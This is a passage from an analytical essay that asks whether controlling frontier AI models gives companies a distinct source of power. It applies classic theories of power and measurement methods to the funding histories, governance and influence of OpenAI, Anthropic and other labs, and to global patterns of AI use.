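Emerson's theory applies to almost every kind of power, including a loan agency's power over a builder who needs capital. As with the power-station strike, we cannot tell from dependence alone which source the power comes from, and Emerson deliberately leaves possessions such as wealth out of the theory because their importance varies from one relation to another. To connect dependence to AI control, we have to show that people need the model and cannot avoid its holder's decisions about it. Needing the holder's investment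 or jobs would be ordinary economic dependence.

A recent application of the theory to AI has the same difficulty. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) argues that a firm whose AI remembers years of conversations gains power over customers who have forgotten most of them. If a customer disputes a refused loan, for example, the firm can cite archived conversations and the customer has no comparable record. The paper offers propositions to test but no measurements. Even if the propositions are true, the power may belong to a bank that runs the assistant and keeps the records, rather than to the company that trained the model.

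### Three ways to find the powerful

Dahl and Emerson both begin with a known pair, A and B. In practice, researchers often have to find out who is powerful first, and American social scientists have argued about how to do this since the 1950s. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, sums up their three methods as looking at who sits, who stands out and who wins.

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills studied who held important positions and concluded that the leaders of large corporations, the federal government and the armed forces dominated the United States. A researcher could apply this method to AI by counting former AI company staff in government posts. The main objection is that people in high positions may be figureheads. Dahl thought this was true of the business leaders who took part in urban renewal in New Haven, Connecticut. Domhoff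 (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, replies that this is hard to believe of the many corporate leaders who have served in the cabinet over the decades.

Floyd Hunter measured power by reputation in *Community Power Structure* (1953), his study of Atlanta. He gave informants a list of forty people and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a project for the community. Dahl objected that the question did not distinguish between issues such as local taxes, schools and efforts to attract industry, so nobody could tell whether the same few people were powerful on every issue. Other critics suspected that informants repeated what they had read in the newspapers. This would be a serious problem with AI companies, which are constantly in the news. An official who names OpenAI as powerful may know of a decision that the company changed, or may only have read a great deal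 about the company.

Dahl preferred to study decisions, and in *Who Governs?* (1961) he examined who in New Haven got policies adopted despite opposition or vetoed others' proposals. Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, agrees that this method comes closest to the formal definition of power, but considers it the hardest to use accurately. Parts of a decision may stay hidden, participants exaggerate or play down their roles, and memories fade. Politicians also have good reason to claim credit for things they did not do.

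Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a deeper criticism in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which was that powerful people can keep an issue off the agenda, leaving no decision to study. They used Dahl's evidence from New Haven, where a citizens' commission never vetoed the proposals of the mayor, Richard Lee. Dahl took this to mean that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might equally have been so powerful that Lee proposed only what he expected it to accept. The same ambiguity arises if a legislature never debates a tax on AI companies, because its members may fear the companies or may not want the tax.

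Claims about hidden influence can become impossible to refute, as Dahl explained in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to run it, a determined believer can suppose that a hidden group does, and then that another group stands behind that one. To show that an AI holder controls an agenda, we would want more definite evidence, such as an abandoned draft of a law and a record of why officials dropped it.

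Another approach is to study organizations that get what they want without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, and includes groups that lobbied little or not at all. If AI holders often got their way without lobbying, that would fit Bachrach and Baratz's account. But an organization can also get its way by luck, because it wants what the government was going to do anyway, so we would still need Dahl's comparison.

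Influence over what people want is even harder to observe. In a preface published by Circus Bazaar in 2025, the political theorist Steven Lukes describes it as a third dimension of power, beyond winning open conflicts and controlling agendas. He declines to make confident claims about how AI will affect power while the technology is still changing. If a model made its users more favourable to its maker, their compliance might look entirely voluntary. In Mann's terms, this would give the maker ideological power, which we would have to measure separately.

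Because each method has different weaknesses, Domhoff recommends combining them. In Dallas, all three led to the same conclusion. Combining methods is still necessary, because *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) finds shortcomings in three newer ones as well: following a decision step by step, asking people whom they consider influential, and comparing outcomes with what each group wanted. Even complete agreement among methods would show only that an AI company is powerful, since an oil company could also hold many positions, have a formidable reputation and win most of its disputes. Finding the source of the power requires comparing the AI company with others.

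### The wealth problem

Control of a frontier model can make a company rich, and the company can then spend the money on lawyers, lobbyists and political campaigns. Comparing it with organizations that are as rich as it is today therefore removes the influence that AI brought through money. But if we ignore its wealth, we credit AI with everything the money does.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose researchers count decisions in which an organization wants one outcome and somebody else wants another.

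| Organization (invented figures) | Decisions won out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI holder today | 50 |
| Organizations as wealthy as the holder was before its frontier model | 30 |
| Organizations as wealthy as the holder is now | 45 |

The total effect of AI control is 50 − 30, or 20 points. Wealth alone raises the success rate from 30 to 45, so 15 of these points come from the wealth that AI control brings. The other 5 points are the holder's advantage over equally rich organizations.

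The 20 points measure how much controlling a frontier model has changed the holder's position. But they cannot separate the capital view from the separate-source view, since a company that discovered a large oil field might have gained just as much. The 5 points can help separate them, because in real data they should shrink to roughly zero if the capital view is right, while some should remain if the separate-source view is right.

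The calculation assumes that no unmeasured factor both helps an organization acquire a frontier model or wealth and helps it win decisions. Suppose the holder has an exceptionally persuasive founder who attracts investors and engineers and also charms officials. If such a founder would add 5 points to any organization's success rate, the fair comparison figures are 35 and 50. The total effect then falls to 15 points, and none of it remains after accounting for wealth.

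The error can also make the remainder too small. Many of the equally rich organizations may be old companies whose decades of political connections helped them grow rich and win disputes. If they would have won only 40 decisions without these connections, the remainder rises from 5 points to 10.

A success rate also differs from Dahl's M because an organization might have won some of its disputes without doing anything. Subtracting one rate from another corrects for this only if all the organizations would have won the same share of disputes without acting. Money may also work differently for an AI holder. An official who hopes for early access to a model might listen more carefully to the AI holder's lobbyists than to those of a bank with the same budget. In that case, part of the influence comes from AI and money together, and subtraction cannot divide it neatly between them.

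Even if all the assumptions hold, a difference of 5 points is hard to detect. With 100 independent decisions for the holder and 100 for the equally rich organizations, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points in either direction. Researchers would need roughly 800 decisions on each side for a 5-point gap to reach twice its standard error, but only 100 to detect the total effect of 20 points. They would therefore need far more data to show that AI control has an effect of its own than to show that AI and the money it brings make a company influential.

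Wealth is hard to measure. A company's market value depends partly on investors' guesses about its future, perhaps including its future political influence. Matching companies by market value may therefore remove some of the influence we are trying to find. Matching them by revenue or cash avoids part of this problem. Researchers should report results for more than one measure of wealth.

Force and legitimacy raise the same difficulty as money. Most companies have no armed force of their own, but an army that relies on a company's frontier model may support that company, so researchers can't assume its force is zero. Researchers can measure legitimacy with surveys of public trust and records of official appointments, but people may trust a company because they like its model. For each source, we need to know what the organization had before its frontier model and what it has now. If public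 trust accounted for 3 of the remaining 5 points in the invented example, only 2 would be left.

Any gap that remains after these controls could also come from luck or from errors in measuring the other sources. Emerson's theory suggests that if AI control is responsible, the holder should do better than equally rich organizations mainly when its opponents need the model and have no good substitute. An average gap of 5 points, for example, might be a gap of 10 against dependent opponents and none against the rest. That pattern would support the separate-source view much better than a gap of 5 points against everybody, which could also result from having good lawyers.

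### Where real data could come from

The most direct design is a matched comparison. Researchers would compare each organization that controls advanced AI with organizations that were similar to it in wealth, public trust and official backing before it had a frontier model, and with a second group that is similar to it in these respects now. They would also have to compare success in similar disputes, because comparing an AI company's success in negotiating contracts with a bank's success in changing tax law would be misleading.

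Developers just behind the frontier make a good comparison for a company that controls frontier AI, because they want many of the same things from the same officials. The comparison is more informative for decisions that affect a single company, such as a building permit or a government contract. When the frontier company persuades a legislature to relax a rule, its rivals benefit too, so they appear equally influential.

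Researchers also need to include the disputes that companies decided not to pursue. Suppose a company wins 30 of 100 disputes, then stops contesting 40 that it was bound to lose. It now wins 30 of 60, so its success rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent even though it has gained no power.

A before-and-after study follows the same company through the release of a new model. The company's headquarters and founders usually stay the same, which removes some of the hidden differences found when comparing companies. Other things change over time, so the study still needs a comparison group. If a company's success rate rises by 12 percentage points after a release, and the rate for similar companies rises by 4 points because the government has become friendlier to business, the estimated effect of the release is 8 points.

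The first weeks after a company releases an AI system are especially informative, because the company has something new to offer or refuse while its revenue has hardly changed. Its market value may already have jumped, though. Most official decisions also take longer than a few weeks, and companies choose their own release dates and may wait for a favourable political moment.

Companies can't choose when a rival releases a better model. If the overtaken company's customers have signed long contracts, it will keep receiving their money for a while, even though new customers no longer need its model. A quick fall in its influence over new customers would favour the separate-source view over the capital view. A company that publishes its model's parameters offers a similar test, because it gives up much of its AI control on a known date but keeps its cash. However, companies may be most willing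 to publish models that no longer give them much advantage, so a small loss of influence would prove little.

Sudden losses of access show how much people depend on a model. After a technical failure or an official order, such as the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, researchers can record which work stops, what customers pay for substitutes and how long they take to switch. These observations correspond to the two parts of Emerson's definition of dependence, the value of the model and the availability of alternatives. A failure of a few hours mostly shows the model's immediate value, because few customers can switch that quickly. A loss that lasts for weeks also shows whether customers have alternatives.

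A customer's dependence on a model during a failure does not by itself show that the model's holder can use that dependence to get its way. That would require seeing the holder threaten to withdraw the model, or withdraw it, and the customer change its behaviour in response. Such cases are not random either, because a company will prefer to threaten customers it can do without, and a threat that works at once may never become public.

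### Few holders and unreliable witnesses

The small number of AI holders weakens all these designs. Suppose we paired each of the three with an equally rich company and the AI holder did better every time. If the two members of each pair were evenly matched, this would still happen by chance one time in eight. Collecting hundreds of decisions only partly solves the problem, because decisions about one company often involve the same officials and the same reputation. Much of the evidence will therefore have to come from close study of individual disputes, supplemented by statistics.

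The three also reached the frontier when other companies tried and failed. If we study only them, we may mistake the qualities that helped them succeed for effects of their success. A better sample would include developers that raised money and hired researchers but never reached the frontier, and any that reached it and fell behind. If the developers that never reached it were as good at influencing governments as the three were before they reached it, good connections would be a less likely explanation for the three companies' later influence.

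Much of the available testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. An AI company that seems indispensable attracts investors and customers more easily, so it has reason to exaggerate how much others need its models. When it faces new regulation, it may prefer to describe itself as one small competitor among many. Similarly, a minister who has abandoned a popular policy might rather blame a powerful company than admit to a change of mind. Researchers should therefore give more weight to what customers pay, and to the terms they accept to keep a model, than to anybody's account of who is powerful.

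## Whether an organization can rise through AI without prior wealth, force or legitimacy

If control of AI is an independent source of power, some organizations should get a capable model first and then gain wealth, official standing and public trust because of it. The histories of AI companies show which came first. Wealth, force and legitimacy need separate checks, because an organization can start with one and lack the others.

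The order in which an organization gained AI and other power is hardest to establish for money, since investors pay for a model before it exists. Elon Musk brought a fortune from cars and rockets to his AI company. A researcher with no savings who raises $100 million also has money before she has a model, but she has it because investors expect her to build a good one. Only wealth the founder already owned, like Musk's, clearly shows that economic power came first.

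### How OpenAI and Anthropic started

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with wealthy backers. Fortune (2015) listed Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business among the donors, and reported donations of $1 billion. Most of this money never arrived. By OpenAI's own account, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk told them to announce a much larger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless". The non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

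In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. Musk then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, according to a timeline OpenAI published during its legal dispute with him. OpenAI refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later the laboratory released GPT-2, a language model that attracted wide attention, and in March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Kahn (2019) contrasted this arrangement with the laboratory's founding purpose in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

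OpenAI therefore had donors' money, but not yet a giant company's, when it first had a leading model. Its refusal of Musk's terms also suggests that a sponsor's wealth did not automatically buy control, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting events this way.

OpenAI's income came much later. Its revenue was just $28 million in the year before it began charging for ChatGPT, then rose to more than $80 million a month, according to a 2023 report reproduced in securitiex's *Complex forecast topic*.

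Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* names Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research; his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy; and at least nine colleagues. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and on the "scaling laws" that predict how models improve with more computing power. They had no great fortune or public office, but other researchers knew their work.

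Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. Anthropic then had about 40 staff, so the second round came to more than $14 million per employee. The company raised this money before the public could use its model, Claude, and almost all of it came from other people's wealth.

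FTX went bankrupt that November. It had paid $500 million for about 8 per cent of Anthropic, crypto.news reports, and in March 2024 its administrators sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. Anthropic survived the collapse of its largest early backer, but this is only limited evidence of independence, because Anthropic already had FTX's money.

### Seven start-ups compared

The table adds five laboratories. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. Musk started xAI in 2023, and it now belongs to SpaceX. Former OpenAI executives founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines in 2025. The last column gives the earliest reasonably well-documented case in which a government did something the company had sought.

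| Start-up | Founders' earlier standing | First money | Computing power | First documented influence on a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Leading researchers; a former Stripe executive; the head of a start-up investor | About $135 million from donors | Cloud companies, above all Microsoft from 2019 | The EU dropped wording in 2023 that treated general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk |
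| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI executives and researchers | $124 million from investors | Google, then also Amazon | California legislators adopted several of its changes to an AI safety bill in 2024 |
| DeepSeek (2023) | Head of a Chinese hedge fund | The fund's own money | Chips that the fund had bought | No clear case |
| Mistral (2023) | Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta | €105 million from investors | A cloud company and a public European supercomputer | France opposed binding EU rules for the largest models in 2023 |
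| xAI (2023) | Musk, among the richest people in the world | Musk, then outside investors | Rented chips, then its own data centre | None separable from Musk's own influence |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI's former chief scientist and two others | $1 billion from investors | Google | No clear case |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | OpenAI's former chief technology officer | $2 billion from investors | Rented; Nvidia and AMD are investors | Albania amended its budget in 2025 to invest $10 million |

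Two of the seven, DeepSeek and xAI, began with wealth their founders already owned. Liang Wenfeng financed DeepSeek from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. The other five depended on donors or investors who trusted the founders' abilities, as did Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, before Google bought it in 2014. But Google, the third AI holder, was already very rich from search advertising, so it fits the amplifier view's prediction that already strong organizations gain control of AI.

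The last column supports the separate-source view less than its length suggests. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued against the high-risk wording in a paper to European officials the year before. But Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same thing, so by Dahl's measure OpenAI's contribution may have been small. Anthropic's influence is clearer, because it proposed amendments in a letter and California legislators then adopted several of them. But by then Anthropic had billions of dollars from Amazon, and the governor vetoed the bill.

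Mistral had influence without a frontier model. It was seven months old and had released only a small model when, in November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the largest models. A former French minister for digital affairs was advising the company, and the French government wanted a national competitor to American AI companies. Thinking Machines had no product when Albania, where its founder Mira Murati was born, decided to invest. Political connections and national pride explain these two cases at least as well as control of advanced AI does.

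### The rising price of entry

A laboratory that repeated OpenAI's early history today would need far more money. In a 2024 study for the research group Epoch AI, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. They put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about $40 million. If the trend simply continued, the cost t years later would be:

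cost = $40 million × 2.4ᵗ

This gives about $550 million for 2026 and more than $1.3 billion for 2027. The estimates leave out salaries and spread the price of the chips over their working life. A laboratory that has to buy its chips before training needs much more money at the start.

Training is also only part of the cost. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At that rate, the $124 million it raised in 2021 would last about two days, although the $5.6 billion covered serving customers as well as training models.

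DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, which seemed to contradict the trend. It calculated this figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip use by a rental price of $2 an hour, leaving out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek did show that a skilled team can come close to the frontier with much less computing than people had assumed. But the richest companies can use cheaper methods too once engineers have found them, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

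Marciniak (2026) describes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* how an early lead reinforces itself. Access to computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next generation of infrastructure. High fixed costs favour companies that can pay for large projects out of their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. A newcomer has to raise money on the expectation of future success at every step, and in larger amounts than its predecessors did; Thinking Machines' first funding round was sixteen times the size of Anthropic's.

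Turning expertise into control of AI may therefore have been possible mainly for laboratories founded before about 2022. If so, the histories of later entrants will look much more like those the capital view describes, and researchers should not average early and late entrants together. AI control could still be distinct from wealth, since a source of power can be cheap to acquire early on and expensive later.

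### Anthropic's backers and their votes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings give the most detailed account of how lent wealth works at an AI holder. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year before (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Third-quarter revenue rose from $1.38 billion to $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic clearly became rich because of its models, as a company might by striking oil, but both the separate-source and capital views predict this.

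The division of votes at Anthropic is more useful evidence. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company after the IPO and Google 13.4 per cent, and that none of these shares carries a vote. Amazon and Google had together invested roughly $51 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven founders organized holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The founders' voting share has no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

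The people who supplied most of the money therefore have no formal say over how Anthropic trains Claude or whom it serves, which should not happen if decisions simply followed ownership. But many technology founders hold special voting shares, because investors would rather own part of a promising company on the founders' terms than none of it. The founders of Google and Facebook kept control this way without a frontier model to offer.

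The backers can also put pressure on Anthropic through its computing contracts. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, came to about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. Even at the pace of its record third quarter, it would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover them. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, but Tully calculates that it cannot cancel 70 per cent, by value, of the $630 billion in computing contracts itemized in the October filing. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

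Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX supply Anthropic with computing power and sell AI models in competition with it. According to the filing, the cloud companies could put their own needs first. Their online marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic has therefore become more dependent on them as demand for its models has grown. It now plans to equip its own data centres, which in Emerson's terms is an attempt to find another supplier.

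Some of Anthropic's funding depends on its AI succeeding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts under which Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chip company Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for equipment. Here the expectation of successful AI is bringing in wealth. But if Anthropic's models fell behind, it could miss the targets and still owe the rent, and its backers would then have much more influence over it than their lack of votes suggests.

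OpenAI's history shows that formal control may count for little in a crisis. In November 2023 the non-profit's board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which then had no seat on the board, offered jobs to him and any employees who followed. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. Microsoft could make the offer because it had money and chips, but the threat worked because the staff knew how to build the models. Quartz reported that after OpenAI's later restructuring, Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, held 27 per cent of the company, and the non-profit foundation kept control with 26 per cent.

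### Rich organizations without a frontier model

Some of the richest companies and states do not have frontier models, which suggests that money is not enough. Meta comes closest to a fair test because it tried hard. In 2025 it spent about $72 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, and paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data company whose founder it put in charge of its AI work. It reportedly offered individual researchers more than $100 million. These efforts made Meta a serious developer but did not put it clearly among the AI holders.

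A rich company's reliance on another company's AI doesn't prove that money cannot buy a frontier model, because the rich company may have chosen not to build one. Apple, which makes much more profit than OpenAI has ever had in revenue, announced in January 2026 that its next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. But Apple had spent far less on AI than its rivals and may have judged that renting was cheaper. The same doubt applies to Amazon and Microsoft, which develop their own models but also own large stakes in companies with better ones.

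Abu Dhabi tried to build its own AI models. In September 2023, a government research institute there released Falcon 180B, which was for a time among the world's strongest open-weight models. The emirate has enormous oil wealth but depends on American permission to import the best chips. In September 2026, its leading AI company, G42, was considering American ownership to protect its chip supply, according to a briefing that appeared with The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. At least part of what Abu Dhabi lacked was political power, rather than money or AI expertise.

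### Laboratories that raised money and failed

The start-ups compared so far are mostly well-known survivors, which makes expertise look more reliable than it is. Inflection AI had nearly everything that OpenAI and Anthropic had. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan, and it raised about $1.5 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models.

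Adept, founded by former OpenAI and Google researchers, raised more than $400 million before Amazon hired its leaders in June 2024. Aleph Alpha in Germany announced funding of more than $500 million in 2023, backed by large German companies and praised by the government. Within a year it had turned from competing on large models to helping organizations use AI. Inflection and Adept ended up supplying staff to much richer companies, as the capital and amplifier views would lead us to expect.

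Money therefore looks necessary but not sufficient for reaching the frontier. No organization discussed here reached it on less than about $100 million, and several spent much more without clearly reaching it. Having famous researchers as well as money did not guarantee success either. Some of the difference between Anthropic and Inflection may be due to timing, luck or commercial judgement. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

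This is evidence against the idea that control of AI goes to whoever has the largest budget, but it does less damage to the capital view as a whole. Biotechnology start-ups also need both scientists and investors, and many well-funded ones fail, but nobody concludes that owning a successful drug is a new source of power. These histories give more modest support to the separate-source view. Two of the three AI holders started with other people's wealth, and in both, the largest investors did not get the deciding vote, although every start-up needed someone rich.

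### Starting without force

Armed force has been neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining control of advanced AI. None of the seven start-ups had it, and no army is known to have trained a frontier model by itself. The American government has the world's most powerful military and far more money than any start-up, but it gets its most capable AI from companies.

State protection is easier to overlook. American start-ups could buy advanced chips without government permission because the US restrictions applied only to exports. DeepSeek relied partly on chips that its parent had bought before the restrictions, and G42 needed licences. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to lobby for their access to chips. They had it because they were based in the United States, and any comparison limited to American companies would miss this advantage.

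### Starting without legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean official backing, public trust or a good reputation among a smaller group. OpenAI and Anthropic began with little of the first two. In May 2023 the White House invited the heads of both companies, along with those of Google and Microsoft, to discuss the risks of AI. Anthropic had released Claude less than two months before and was still a small business. It therefore got official attention soon after it showed what it could build, and well before it had large revenue. But the invitation does not show that the government conceded anything, because governments often consult experts who have little power.

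Both laboratories did have a strong reputation among researchers and a moral purpose that attracted money. OpenAI promised to benefit humanity without needing to make a profit. Several of Anthropic's first investors, including Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had already given money to causes connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and worries about dangers from AI. The shared norms of this existing network helped direct wealth to Anthropic, so the company began with some of what Mann calls ideological power, even though most people had never heard of it.

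That network later became a political liability. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that the Trump administration deeply distrusts effective altruism. By July 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that had refused to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company was still the most valuable start-up in the world. Its wealth evidently did not come from official approval. But tobacco companies have also stayed rich for decades while governments campaigned against their products, so Anthropic's success without official favour fits the capital view too.

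## Whether access to AI follows existing hierarchies

An office worker who subscribes to Claude, a university that downloads a Chinese open-weight model, and Google all have access to AI. The office worker can only use a model on terms its provider sets. The university has the model's weights (its trained parameters), so it can run the model on its own machines and alter it without permission. Google can also train a new model from scratch and decide who gets it, so it controls AI in the full sense.

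The difference matters most when someone wants to take access away. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of programming software, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf was a paying customer and wanted to remain one. Marciniak points out that a provider's terms of service can determine what research it permits and when it may suspend an account, and that customers can rarely negotiate them. A government can also interrupt use, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Many people can therefore use a model without controlling whether they keep access to it, although nobody can recall weights that have already been downloaded.

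### Use by country and income

Microsoft publishes some of the broadest figures on AI use. It estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI in each country by adjusting usage data from its own products to represent the whole population. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) with the newest figures, which come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

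| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries has widened in percentage points, and Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The ratio between the two groups' rates of use has hardly changed, though, because use has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in both.

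Some of the gap in access to AI reflects older inequalities. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity or an internet connection, and finds that the gap widens sharply in countries where GDP per head is below $20,000. Language also matters. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, fewer people use AI than would be expected from income and internet access.

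The order among rich countries is more surprising. The United Arab Emirates comes first, with more than 70 per cent of working-age people using AI, and Singapore second, with 64.3 per cent. The United States is 21st, at 33 per cent, although it is home to all three AI holders and has the world's strongest armed forces. A country can evidently lead in using AI and still have very little control over it. The Emirates, for example, depend on American chip licences.

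OpenAI's data suggest that poorer countries are catching up faster. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, compares the number of ChatGPT users with each country's internet population in May 2024 and May 2025. Growth was especially fast in countries with a GDP per head of between $10,000 and $40,000. OpenAI says adoption in the poorest countries was growing more than four times as fast as in the richest. But fast growth from a very low base can still leave a large gap, and counting only people who are already online leaves out many of the poorest. The figures are also older than Microsoft's latest and cover only one product.

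Anthropic measures how heavily each country uses Claude. Its usage index is:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. In September 2025, Anthropic reported values of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Anthropic found that India accounted for 5.8 per cent of all Claude use that November, more than any country except the United States, but because India's population is so large, the average Indian used it very little.

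To see how use varies with income, Anthropic (2026), in a report called *Economic primitives*, took a random sample of a million conversations from one week in November 2025 and assigned them to countries by internet address. GDP per head that was 1 per cent higher went with 0.7 per cent more use per head. Economists call the 0.7 an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. For larger differences in income the relationship becomes:

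use in B ÷ use in A = (income in B ÷ income in A)^0.7

Suppose that GDP per head is $10,000 in country A and $40,000 in country B. With an income elasticity of 0.7, we would expect people in B to use Claude about 2.6 times as much as people in A (4^0.7 ≈ 2.6), although their income is four times as high. By this measure, access to Claude is unequal, but less so than income.

The coefficient describes a pattern across countries, and Anthropic warns that income may be a proxy for other causes. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the same data and argued that income does not explain use among middle-income countries, where much of humanity lives. This does not refute the worldwide pattern, because correlations usually weaken when the sample is limited to countries with similar incomes. But it does mean that a middle-income country's GDP per capita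 is little help in predicting whether it uses Claude more than other middle-income countries do.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations from February 2026. After adjusting for population, the 20 countries that used Claude most accounted for 48 per cent of use, up from 45 per cent. But within the United States, the share of the top five states fell from 30 to 24 per cent in six months. Differences between states have more to do with occupation than income, because states with many programmers use Claude most.

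Two people with the same subscription may also get different things out of it. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, even after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model and the country. If people learn by using AI, countries that started early will keep some advantage after others get the same models. But early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who got poor results may have stopped using it. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that typical conversations about the best-paid third of work used twice as much computing as those about the worst-paid third.

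All this fits the amplifier and capital views, but it is weak evidence against the separate-source view. Anthropic and OpenAI sell ordinary subscriptions to almost anybody in the countries they serve, so they make few decisions about particular customers. Car ownership also rises with income, but that isn't evidence about whether carmakers have a special kind of power. Comparing access with existing hierarchies is more useful where those who control AI refuse access to some people.

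### Who can hold the weights

A customer who is refused access to a closed model loses little if they can download an equally good open-weight model the same day. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, found that open models lagged behind closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. A year later, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and put the average lag at about three months. According to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI largely caught up with Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3, which beat them on at least one independent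 benchmark. The American companies have since released stronger models, and the best open-weight models are again some months behind.

These figures probably understate how far ahead the holders are. Researchers measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its maker may have used it internally for months by then. Developers can also train a model to catch up on familiar benchmarks without making it equally good at everything else. The lag may be longest in the abilities that holders restrict, such as finding flaws in software.

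Model weights are also of little use without hardware to run them. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, the weights alone take up 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A ministry or a university can afford such a server, but most individuals have to rent one or pay somebody else to run the model. Open weights therefore spread control well beyond the rich companies that can train models, but mainly to organizations that can afford the hardware.

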